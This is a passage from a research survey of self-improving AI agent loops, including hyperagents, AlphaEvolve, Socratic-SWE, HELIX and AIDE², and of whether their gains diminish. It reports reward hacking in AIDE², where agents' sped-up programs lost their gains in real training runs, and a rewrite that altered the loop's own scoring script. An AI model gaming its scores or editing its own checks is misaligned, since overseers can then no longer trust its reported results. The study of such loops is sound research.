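A comparison with the earlier test supports the same conclusion. In that test, transferred hyperagents with fixed meta-agents reached 0.630 after 50 rounds. When the meta-agents could keep improving themselves, the median was only 0.640 after 200 rounds.

The benchmark may be partly responsible. ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader for such solutions, scored 0.670 on the same test problems. If o4-mini cannot do much better than that under any instructions, an improver that was still getting better would have had little room to show it. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence of compounding, though compounding could still occur on a task with more room for progress.

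### Improving a strong human-built grader

In another run, the researchers replaced the bare task agent with ProofAutoGrader and paired it with a transferred meta-agent. This run did not start from zero, because the grader already had detailed instructions and a working output format. Its developers had also found that its scores correlated strongly with those of human experts.

After 200 rounds, the best agent's accuracy was 0.700 on the test problems, compared with 0.670 for ProofAutoGrader. On the full benchmark, the agent scored 0.601 and ProofAutoGrader scored 0.561. Both did worse on the full benchmark, so the test problems were probably easier than average. The full benchmark also includes problems that guided the search, which may slightly inflate the agent's score.

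Most of the improvement came from grading partly correct solutions. ProofAutoGrader correctly identified 13 of the "almost correct" solutions, and the evolved grader identified 43. For solutions with partial progress, the count rose from 47 to 72. However, the evolved grader was stricter and recognized fewer of the fully correct solutions. The average size of the errors hardly changed, falling from 0.178 to 0.175.

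The new instructions require the grader to check each milestone in the guidelines before awarding 0 points, which should help with any set of solutions. They also give the expected frequency of each grade, with 6 points for only about 5% or 6% of solutions. Those frequencies suit this benchmark's mix of grades but might make grading worse elsewhere. The four-point gain over a strong human design comes from one selected agent and has no confidence interval, but it is still more persuasive than a much larger gain over an agent that could not format its answer.

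### Editing the search, and the remaining limits

In a preliminary experiment, the newest agent could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which was random selection at first. In every run, the meta-agents soon added a bonus for agents with few children, much like the bandit formula that GPT-4 had written in STOP. Some later versions of the rule also increased exploration when progress stalled.

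The median score, averaged over paper review and robot design, was 0.491 with the editable rule, 0.428 with random choice throughout, and 0.532 with the handwritten rule. None of the differences is statistically significant. The evolved rules combined sensible ideas but were complicated and inconsistent between runs, and the results gave no reason to abandon the handwritten rule. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), a follow-up that adopts the hyperagent design, also keeps the handwritten rule.

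Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the current DGM-H has limitations that "constrain truly unbounded progress". They report that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds, and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be the cause. As a remedy, they propose letting the tasks, evaluators and search strategy change along with the agents. That would remove some of the system's limits but make it harder to tell whether a rising score reflects a better agent or an easier test.

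## Loops that also change the model or its training

The loops described so far rewrite an agent's scaffold but never change the model's weights. Some systems go further. AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of the models it runs on, and Socratic-SWE trains a coding model on tasks the model writes. HELIX is a design for improving the scaffold and the model in turn, though its developers have carried out only the scaffold half. AIDE² keeps its models frozen, but the agent it improves does AI research, which includes training other models.

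### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind program that uses Gemini models to improve algorithms. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. At each step, AlphaEvolve draws an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt with other good programs and their scores. A Gemini model proposes edits, the scoring function tests the edited program, and the result goes into the database. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones.

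AlphaEvolve's model can generate additions to its own instructions, and these additions evolve in a separate database. The rest of the search procedure stays as its developers wrote it.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a kernel, a low-level program that multiplies matrices on Google's AI chips during Gemini's training. The kernel splits each large multiplication into blocks, and the best block size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the block size. It scored each rule by the kernel's measured running time on half of a collection of real matrix shapes, and the team kept the other half for a final test. The rule changes only how the kernel divides the work, so AlphaEvolve could not gain speed by making the kernel compute something else.

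The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues report that engineering time fell from several months to days, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the reduction as weeks to days.

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. If that saves 1% of total training time, the kernel originally took up about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore shorten training by only about 5%, so larger gains have to come from other parts of the system.

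Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models, so there is a loop from Gemini to AlphaEvolve and back. But the loop is slow and depends on people at each stage. Engineers chose the kernel, wrote the test and put the winning rule into production. The loop closes only when Google trains a new Gemini and someone connects it to AlphaEvolve, which probably takes months. A 1% reduction in training time also doesn't improve the new model unless Google uses it for more training, and even then 1% more training would make little difference.

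AlphaEvolve's other contributions to Google's computing are of similar size. It found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. It also found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit for a future chip, although software that Google uses later in the design process independently caught them too.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the program as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips, which now include one of its circuit designs. In two days, the program also found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small, fast memory. This work had previously taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training, but it reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, perhaps because Klarna's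 code had more room for improvement than Google's.

### A model that writes its own training tasks

*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to repair software by having it write repair tasks and then solve them. The training changed the model's weights directly, while the scaffold, mini-swe-agent, stayed fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine does the reverse, changing the scaffold and keeping the model's weights fixed.

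Each round has three stages:

1. A somewhat larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, reads records of the small model's past attempts. It turns recurring mistakes and successful methods into short documents called skills, each of which states when a method applies and what steps it involves.
2. The small model receives a skill and a real software project, and writes a repair task with tests. The program rejects the task if it refers to code that doesn't exist, if its tests give unstable results, or if no valid repair exists.
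3. The small model attempts the accepted tasks. Reinforcement learning then adjusts its weights to favor attempts that fix the fault without breaking anything else.

The model also earns a reward for writing useful tasks. Training on a task pushes the weights in some direction, g. A separate set of trusted tasks gives a target direction, G, in which the weights would have to move for the model to do better on them. The reward for a valid task is

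R = cos(g, G)

This is 1 if the two directions coincide, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. An invalid task scores 0. The model therefore can't score well just by writing valid tasks that teach it nothing relevant.

Xiao and colleagues compared Socratic-SWE with five other methods in which a model generates its own training material. Each method used the same small model and 12,000 training tasks per round. The team ran the two strongest methods for five rounds and the others for three. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified.

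| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic-SWE | 42.6% | 46.2% | 48.4% | 50.4% | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| SSR | 42.6% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 47.8% | 48.0% |
| Socratic-Zero | 42.6% | 45.2% | 46.4% | 45.8% | – | – |
| Absolute-Zero | 42.6% | 44.2% | 45.0% | 44.4% | – | – |
| SPIRAL | 42.6% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.0% | – | – |
| R-Zero | 42.6% | 43.2% | 42.0% | 41.8% | – | – |

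Four of the five rival methods peaked in the first or second round, then solved one to six fewer of the 500 problems. These declines may be chance, but those methods had clearly stopped improving. R-Zero rewards the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, which Xiao and colleagues consider too noisy a signal for partial repairs. SSR, which plants bugs in working code and trains the model to fix them, kept improving for longer. The comparison may be unfair to some of the other methods because the team had to adapt them to software repair.

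Socratic-SWE's gains shrank with each round. Its five rounds added 18, 11, 10, 6 and 2 solved problems, and the cumulative gain was 3.6 points after one round, 5.8 after two and 7.8 after three. Xiao and colleagues describe this as "acceleration" compared with SSR's slower progress. They attribute the shrinking gains to the fixed pool of software projects, since new tasks increasingly repeat old ones as the collection of skills covers more of what those projects can teach.

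In the ablations, three rounds of training reached 46.2% without any skills and 48.0% with skills that people wrote by hand, compared with 50.4% with skills from the model's own records. On these figures, the records account for 2.4 of the 7.8 points, or 12 problems, a difference that could be due to chance. Using a larger model to extract the skills made little difference, as the small model still scored 49.8% when it extracted its own.

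None of the ablations has the untrained model write the tasks for every round. Such a run would show whether a model that gets better at repair also writes better tasks, which recursive improvement requires.

After three rounds, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose by 4.5 points, which is only four more tasks out of 89. It is still encouraging that the score rose, because the training tasks were all software repair and the Terminal-Bench tasks involve general command-line work.

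### Improving the scaffold and the model in turn

A better scaffold produces cleaner records of successful work, which make better training material for the model, and a newly trained model may need a different scaffold. *HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) therefore proposes a cycle in which researchers build many scaffolds for the current model, train the model on what those scaffolds produced, then rebuild the scaffolds for the new model.

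So far, Fan and Huang have carried out only the building stage. They divided four open-source coding agents into interchangeable parts, then tested one of the agents, Pi, and 64 variants of it that borrowed parts from the others. Each agent made one attempt at each of 100 programming tasks, using the same model. Pi solved 50, the best variant solved 52, and 23 variants solved none.

The best of the 64 variants beat Pi by two tasks, which is weak evidence of any improvement. Pi later attempted each task ten times and averaged 52.9%, slightly above the winner's single score. On a sample of 55 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the winner and Pi each solved 44, while two other variants each solved 46.

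Between them, the 65 scaffolds solved 79 of the 100 tasks, which Fan and Huang present as a sign of what a varied collection can achieve. Much of that total probably comes from having 65 attempts, since Pi alone solved 72 tasks at least once in ten attempts. To use the collection in practice, an agent would need to predict which scaffold will work on each task.

For the training stage, Fan and Huang converted 200 attempts into 438 training records, many of them comparisons. In one comparison, two scaffolds fixed the same fault in pytest, a Python testing tool, but one fix removed a field that other code relied on, which broke two older tests. A model trained on this pair can learn to prefer the fix that keeps the field. Fan and Huang state that they did not train an updated model, so the training stage has not contributed to the scores yet.

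*HarnessX* (2026) compares a baseline that evolves the scaffold around a frozen model with a full system that also trains the model by reinforcement learning. With training, the best success rate rose from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, and from 49.0% to 54.0% on WebShop, a simulated online store. The two versions performed alike until training took effect in the fourth round, which makes it more likely that training caused the difference. However, these are peak scores, which a lucky round can inflate, and the trained version used extra computation.

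Training can also undo the benefit of a good scaffold. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) reports that an evolved scaffold becomes closely fitted to how its model plans and acts, so changing the weights later may disrupt that fit. Training a weaker model to copy a stronger model's work is therefore risky. The paper recommends correcting the weaker model at points it reaches in its own attempts.

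Other designs handle the problem through the order of the steps. *Co-Harness* (2026) holds one half fixed while it improves the other. *VACE* (2026) tests every proposed scaffold with the newly trained model before adopting it.

In these designs, training mainly makes the model better at tasks. *Evo²* (2026) instead trains the model that proposes scaffold changes and keeps the task model fixed, so any rise in scores has to come from better scaffolds. Among designs that train weights, it is the closest to a hyperagent with an editable meta-agent, because training changes the part that makes the improvements.

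### AIDE²: a loop that improves an AI researcher

AIDE² rewrites the code of an agent that does AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues developed it at the company Weco AI and describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). The research agent receives a working program and a measure of quality, then edits the program until it has spent a fixed sum of money. Its tasks include training machine-learning models, solving optimization puzzles and improving other agents' scaffolds.

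For each task t, the agent sees a public score while it works. It then submits one solution, x_t, and the program scores that on private data. The agent's grade is the average private score over T tasks:

g = (1/T) × Σ private score(x_t)

A second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far. The program keeps the rewrite only if its grade is higher. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the public scores, so a loop that relied on those scores would have accepted them.

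In the main run, the second agent was always AIDE-human, so the rewritten agent never rewrote itself. Weco's engineers had developed AIDE-human over two years. It used Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Despite the paper's title, the main run has the same structure as ADAS, in which one fixed agent designs the others.

The run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposed rewrites, of which the program accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for AIDE-human. In two other complete runs, the program accepted only two and four rewrites. The seven accepted rewrites improved the grade by an average of about 0.011, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, so the program may have accepted some of them by chance.

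The team also tested agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the search. The table shows the average scores and standard errors for the starting agent, the versions accepted at steps 47 and 85, and AIDE-human.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (optimization puzzles) | MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | FML-Bench (machine-learning research) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
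| Step 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Step 85 | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| AIDE-human | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent clearly beat AIDE-human on ALE-Bench and probably on WeatherBench 2, which was a single task with three runs. The two agents were about equal on the other two benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than there is for most loops, because the tasks were new and the baseline was a serious human design. The tests on WeatherBench 2 and FML-Bench also used different models from the search.

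Two changes to the research agent stand out. The starting agent always built on its best solution, while the final one divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. The starting agent also put its entire history into most prompts, but the final agent uses a short summary. This made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run, which allows more attempts on a fixed budget.

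A good scaffold could sometimes make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final scaffold, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1,796 with the starting one. But on MLE-Bench, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

Srikanth and colleagues also checked for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The agents had to speed up small programs used in training neural networks. A result counted as a hack if the program ran faster in isolation but lost more than half of the speed-up, or crashed, inside a real training run. The hacking rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the starting agent to 32% (12 of 38) for the final one. AIDE-human's rate was 39%, only three cases more than the final agent's.

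One rewrite repaired a scoring script that marked every test case in a task as failed whenever one case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop could have exploited this fault but fixed it instead. But the repair means that a rewrite could affect how the program scored its own work, and part of the rise in the grade may come from the repair.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested self-reference directly by having the evolved agent from step 47 do the rewriting and comparing it with AIDE-human in the same role. Each made three 50-step runs, starting from the step-47 agent. The average final grades were 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with AIDE-human. The evolved agent got near its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human, but the team considers three runs each too few to show a difference. The results therefore do not clearly show that becoming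 better at research made the agent better at improving research agents.

### What laboratories report about AI building AI

AI companies now use their models for much of the routine work of building new ones. Chen and colleagues cite an Anthropic essay reporting that Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged into its software as of May 2026. The essay describes a progression from people writing all the code to agents designing and training their own successors. It places current practice just before that final stage, with agents handing work to other agents. People still choose which research problems to pursue, which the essay identifies as the bottleneck.

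The share of code that AI writes is different from the share of progress it contributes. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time needed to build a model, and choosing experiments, waiting for training runs and judging results take the rest. If AI made the coding instant, each model would still take 60% as long as before.

Google DeepMind's reports are more specific about what the AI changed. The 2026 update quotes Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, describing "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies" (TPUs are Google's AI chips). But Novikov and colleagues note that designing a chip often takes years, so any benefit to the next model arrives slowly.

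Neither company describes an unattended loop. Chen and colleagues use the term "closed loop" only for a system that generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini does not meet that definition because it depended on engineers at each stage. The companies may have gone further internally than they have published.

Chen and colleagues divide the bottleneck in choosing research into two problems. The first is checking whether a result is good, which is easier when a test or proof can settle it. The second is deciding what is worth testing, which better tests don't solve. For example, AlphaEvolve could search for a faster kernel only after an engineer had decided that the kernel was worth speeding up.

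## Did the returns diminish?

In most of the loops with published progress records, the gains shrank over the run. SICA's best score on SWE-bench Verified, for example, rose by 21 points in its first four iterations and by 15 in the next ten. However, that is one noisy run, and a curve can flatten for reasons unrelated to the limits of self-improvement.

The table compares the main loops. The model's weights and the benchmark tasks stayed fixed in all of them.

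| System | What could be edited | What else stayed fixed | Start and end score | Iterations | Runs reported | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver's code | The meta-utility | 61% at the start; later scores only in a graph (parity) | 4 | 5 | About 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round |
| Gödel Agent | The policy and the code that improves it | The goal and the scoring | About 30% to 64.2% (MGSM) | Up to 30 steps | 6 | About $15 |
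| SICA | The agent's whole codebase | The utility function and the rule of building on the best version | 17% to 51% (50 SWE-bench problems) | 15 | 1 | About $7,000 |
| DGM, SWE-bench | The agent's prompts, tools and workflow | The archive, parent selection and diagnosis | 20.0% to 50.0% (200 problems at most) | 80 | 1 | About $22,000 |
| DGM, Polyglot | The same | The same | 14.2% to 30.7% (all 225 exercises) | 80 | 3 | At most about $400 for testing |
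| HGM | The agent's code | The search rules | 40.0% to 56.7% (60 SWE-bench problems) | 800 tests, about 55 agents | 1 | 517 CPU-hours |
| DGM-Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta-agent | Parent selection | 0.0 to 0.710 (paper review) | 100 | 5 | About 84 million tokens |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The search rules | 50.8% to 93.2% (Polyglot sample) | 24 changes, 200 tests | 1 | 40 hours on a server with eight GPUs |
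| AIDE² | The research agent's code | The agent that does the rewriting | 0.703 to 0.778 (average grade) | 99 proposals | 3 | Eight days |

The scales, models and starting agents differ too much to rank the loops by these results. The results also show only the start and end of each run, while whether returns diminished depends on what happened in between. SICA is the most useful case because Robeyns and colleagues report a score for every version.

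### SICA's curve

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points must eventually shrink. Log-odds correct for this because they have no upper limit. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 because it halves the number of failures.

| Version | Best score so far | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
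|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | – | – |
| 4 | 38% | 21 | 1.10 |
| 9 | 47% | 9 | 0.37 |
| 14 | 53% | 6 | 0.24 |

The gains shrink on both scales, but the later ones are too small to distinguish from noise. A score on 50 problems has a standard error of about 7 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 10 points. The true error of the difference is somewhat smaller because every version was tested on the same problems. Even so, the scores varied widely from one version to the next.

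Tracking the best score so far also makes the curve flatten somewhat. Suppose the program had tested fifteen identical agents, with a standard error of 7 points on each score. On average, the best score would be about 8 points above the agents' true ability after five tests, about 11 after ten, and about 12 after fifteen. The curve would rise quickly and then level off without any improvement in the agents.

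Averaging successive versions avoids this problem. Versions 0 to 3 averaged 17.5%, versions 4 to 7 34.5%, versions 8 to 11 41.0%, and versions 12 to 15 43.8%. In log-odds, the gains are 0.91, 0.28 and 0.11, so they still shrink, but only the first is clearly larger than chance would produce.

SICA's loop was meant to improve results on four benchmarks, including SWE-bench. The best average across the four rose by 7.3 points in the middle five iterations, compared with 3.0 in the first five and 3.3 in the last five. Version 4, which made the largest jump on SWE-bench, also cost the most, at $2.70 per problem, and had the lowest LiveCodeBench score of the run.

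### The Darwin Gödel Machine's curve

Zhang and colleagues plot DGM's progress but give few of the numbers behind it. The three available scores from the winning lineage are 20.0% for the starting agent, 40.5% for agent 24, and 50.0% for the final agent.

If the agents are numbered in the order the loop created them, the first 24 iterations added 1.00 in log-odds and the other 56 added 0.38, so progress per iteration was about six times as fast in the first stage. The later gain is less likely than SICA's to be due to chance. A score of 40.5% corresponds to 81 of 200 problems, and the final agent solved 100, a difference of nearly two standard errors.

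The Darwin Gödel Machine was still improving late in its run, though more slowly. Its best agent descended from a weaker one at iteration 56, so it must have appeared in the last 24 iterations. The control without self-reference leveled off earlier.

### Evidence from repeated runs

The repeated held-out tests by Darzi and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their edit predictor chose one of eight proposed changes at each of 24 steps. The table shows the average scores of the agent created at the first step and the agent finally chosen.

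| Model and benchmark | Start | First step | Final agent | First step's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 83.8% | 86.6% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.1% | 65.2% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 82.3% | 87.0% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 50% |

Returns fell sharply within these searches. The first step supplied between a fifth and a half of the gain, compared with the roughly 4% it would have supplied if every step had contributed equally. However, the first step had an advantage, because the researchers had already tested 96 other edits to fit the predictor.

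Another version could not distinguish between the first eight proposals, so it took the earliest. Its first agents averaged 81.7%, 57.4%, 80.6% and 22.2% in the same four settings, almost exactly the starting scores. On average, then, the edits had almost no effect, and the improvement came from choosing well among them.

### Why a curve flattens

A curve like SICA's could flatten because the score has a maximum, the loop has used up the easy fixes to a weak starting agent, the frozen model has reached its limit, or the search has stopped producing new ideas. A harder benchmark would address the first problem, a better model the third, and a better search the fourth.

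If gains shrank only because scores cannot exceed 100%, they would shrink in percentage points but hold steady in log-odds. SICA's and DGM's gains shrank on both scales, although log-odds are an imperfect correction because nobody has established that equal steps on that scale are equally hard. The two systems' final scores, near 50%, were also far below what newer models achieved on the same benchmark. The limit matters more for the Mendel system's Polyglot result, since a score of 93.2% leaves only four of 59 exercises unsolved and further improvement would hardly show.

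The gain from self-improvement seems to depend more on what the starting scaffold lacks than on how low its starting score is. Darzi and colleagues' starting scaffold already ran the tests and retried after a failure. The predictor's gains in log-odds were 0.33, 0.33, 0.44 and 0.34, although the starting scores ranged from 22% to 82%. DGM gained 1.39 on SWE-bench and SICA gained 1.63, and both started with agents that had to rewrite a whole file to change one line.

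This comparison mixes different models and search methods, and DGM and SICA have no held-out SWE-bench scores. It is still consistent with the kinds of changes made. DGM had made most of its gain by the time it added a precise editor, and a loop can make that fix only once.

A search can stall well below what its frozen model can do. HGM and the Mendel system by Liu and colleagues were compared with the same model, starting agent and budget. HGM's agent solved nine fewer of the 59 Polyglot exercises than Mendel's did, so the model was not what limited HGM. Each result comes from one search, but the gap is large.

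Changing the model gives mixed results. DGM's final scaffold did better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older Claude. Mendel's Polyglot scaffold scored 93.3% on the full benchmark with Qwen and 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But on the SWE-bench sample, Mendel's scaffold scored slightly lower with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (75.0%) than with Qwen (78.3%). A plateau can therefore depend on how well the model fits the scaffold, as well as on the model's general strength.

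The model was a more obvious limit on improvement in SICA's reasoning experiment, where a scaffold had little to add and o3-mini did better alone than inside the agent.

A search that keeps drawing on the same range of ideas has diminishing returns, even if it never repeats itself. If the quality of edits follows a bell curve, each tenfold increase in effort adds less than the one before: the best of 10 edits is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2.

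A loop can escape this pattern by building on its successes, so that the next edits start from a better agent. How well this works depends on the search. DGM improved more than the version that always built on its top-scoring agent. Mendel's advantage over HGM also suggests that the search matters, because the main difference between them was the evidence shown to the agent before each change.

Liu and colleagues' theoretical model gives a reason to expect the opposite of diminishing returns. In the model, a scaffold has L parts, d of them faulty, and a task succeeds only if all k parts it uses are sound. The chance of success is

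((L − d) / L)^k

If a scaffold has 20 parts and each task needs four of them, repairing one of ten faults raises the success rate from 6.3% to 9.2%, while repairing the last fault raises it from 81.5% to 100%. Each repair raises the rate by more than the one before, because a repaired part helps only when the other parts a task needs also work. If real scaffolds work like this, a flattening curve means that the loop is finding fewer faults or introducing new ones.

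The evidence suggests that much of the early rise in SICA and DGM came from repairing a weak initial scaffold, and that the quality of the search strongly affects where a run levels off. It is not enough to measure how much each factor contributed. That would require testing several search methods with several models, starting from both a weak and a strong scaffold, and repeating each combination.

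### The set of reachable edits

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, offer a general argument about when such loops must level off. They consider an agent that revises its work in rounds and score the quality of each draft from 0 to 1. If the first draft has quality V₀ and round t adds a gain ηₜ, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

An agent that starts at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 can gain at most 0.8 in total. A gain of even 0.001 in every round would exceed that after 800 rounds, so the gains must eventually approach zero. If the changes available to the agent can raise its quality only to B, its total gain is at most B − V₀, where V₀ is its starting quality, and it levels off sooner.

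Gains can stay above some fixed minimum only if the set of reachable edits keeps growing. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this set can grow while the model is frozen, because an agent can build new tools. In their example, an agent writes a script for running tests in isolation, which it can use in later rounds to check fixes that it previously could not check.

They assume that a frozen model still limits how far an agent can improve, whatever scaffold surrounds it. On this view, progress must eventually end, but it need not be slow or steady before then. They conclude that safety audits triggered only by new training could miss an agent that has become more capable by rewriting its scaffold.

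The argument is sound, but it doesn't show when gains on a particular curve will shrink, and they could grow from one round to the next for a long time first. It holds for any score with a maximum, even if the agent's abilities grow forever. New tools can raise the level at which a loop flattens on a benchmark like SWE-bench, but endless gains would require a measure without an upper limit.

Adding agents does not remove the ceiling either. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best answer from several agents reaches the highest of their individual ceilings but cannot exceed it. A majority vote can do better, but only if fewer than half the agents fail on any given task. In their test of 30 agents from one model family, a majority of the agents failed on 23 of 55 tasks.

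### 1,650 benchmark runs and 401 work sessions

The team tested repeated revision on 55 problems from SWE-bench Lite. They used two Claude models, a weaker Haiku and a stronger Sonnet, and gave the agent four rounds on each problem. In later rounds, the agent saw either nothing from its previous attempt, its previous fix, or that fix and the tests it still failed. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 1,650 runs.

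The score for each problem was the share of its tests that passed. The average improvement in the best score so far was:

| Model | Round 1 to 2 | Round 2 to 3 | Round 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

Part of this decline comes from the experiment's design. The program stopped working on a problem once it was solved and counted zero gain for that problem's remaining rounds, so fewer problems could contribute in each successive round. The unsolved problems were also harder.

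A rough correction divides the gains by the share of runs that could still improve. For Sonnet, that share fell from 113 of 275 to 49 of 275. If these counts cover the same runs as the average gains, the gain per unsolved run fell from about 0.38 to 0.16, a smaller decline than in the raw figures. The correction cannot account for the remaining problems being harder.

In these runs, the agent revised a solution to one problem while its scaffold stayed the same, so they are also not examples of self-modification. They show that extra search within a fixed setup brings shrinking gains, which is the less disputed half of the argument.

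Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues examined 401 sessions of ordinary AI-assisted programming at a software company. A session is a series of saved changes, or commits, less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, commits added and deleted fewer lines as the session went on. In the typical session, the later commits were about half the size of the earlier ones.

In 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed, human programmers' commits also shrank, each to about 86% of the size of the previous one, compared with about 77% in the AI sessions. At those rates, a fifth commit would be 55% of the size of the first for humans and 35% for AI. People tend to make large changes first and polish them afterwards, so the decline doesn't indicate a limit specific to AI. Lines changed are also a poor measure of progress, since a one-line correction can matter more than a thousand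 new lines.

### The experiment they did not run

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to test the other half of their argument. It would keep the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can write new tools and keep them for later rounds. Every agent would complete every round, even after solving a problem.

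They would measure the gain in each round and also coverage, the share of problems an agent solves at least once in many attempts. Coverage helps show whether a better scaffold solves problems that were previously out of reach or just solves the same ones more reliably. In the HELIX experiments, for example, the agent Pi's coverage over ten attempts was almost 20 points above its average score. A new scaffold could close that gap without helping Pi solve any new problems.

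No one has yet tested the hypothesis that a frozen model's reach can grow in this way. If it is right, coverage will level off with each of the first three scaffolds, at a higher level whenever a tool adds new reach. Only with the scaffold that builds tools could that level rise during the run. If coverage is the same for all four, rewriting the scaffold does not extend what the agent can do, and checking only the model would miss nothing in these cases.

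### What economists mean by returns

Economic models of software progress define returns differently from gains per iteration. They ask how many times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input:

r = doublings of output / doublings of cumulative research input

Output here means something like software efficiency, which can keep doubling. Doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as efficient if r is 2, and about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

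If AI does the research, better software also means more research. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, provided nothing else holds research back, and more time if r is below 1. Each doubling of cumulative input requires twice as much new work as the previous one, so a loop's gains per iteration can shrink even when r is not low.

SICA's figures show why these experiments cannot supply r. Suppose the odds of solving a problem, p / (1 − p), stand in for output, and each iteration counts as one unit of research. The result depends on how much earlier work the starting agent represents:

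| Earlier work counted | Versions 0–4 | Versions 4–9 | Versions 9–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 iteration's worth | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 100 iterations' worth | 28 | 8 | 5 |

Each entry is the number of times the odds double when the input doubles. Returns are below 1 and roughly constant if we assume little earlier work, but far above 1 and falling steeply if we assume a lot. The same scores support either result, and there is no agreed way to count the human effort that went into the first agent and the model it uses.

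The choice of output is just as arbitrary. Doubling the odds of fixing a Django bug is not the same as doubling the efficiency of AI software, and it may not make the agent better at research. Most of the money in these runs also went to testing rather than devising changes.

A better experiment would measure something that can keep improving, such as the cost of reaching a fixed score, and repeat the loop at several budgets. SICA's average cost per problem fell by only 11%, which is too little to fit a trend.

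### The skeptic's reading and the proponent's

A skeptic sees quick gains followed by a plateau. STOP's later rewrites mostly refined earlier ones, and hyperagents leveled off within a few hundred rounds. Training the model does not always prevent diminishing returns, since Socratic-SWE's gains also shrank with each round.

In the papers surveyed by Chen and colleagues, self-improvement is stronger when the signal guiding it is more reliable. They rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable signal and a model's unaided judgment of its own work as the least. Coding loops are guided by tests, which are relatively reliable. If progress flattens even in these loops, loops in fields without such tests may do worse.

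A proponent can reply that a plateau often results from flaws in the particular search. DGM's archive let it recover after producing weaker agents, and Mendel's search went further than HGM's with the same model. Most of these runs made a hundred changes or fewer, and researchers have had little chance to tune the methods. Better models can also bring further gains, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with DGM's scaffold.

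The proponent makes a strong case that these loops have not yet hit a hard limit, but a weaker case for lasting returns. People outside the loops developed the better search rules and models, so the resulting gains are not returns on self-modification. In the hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish "unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

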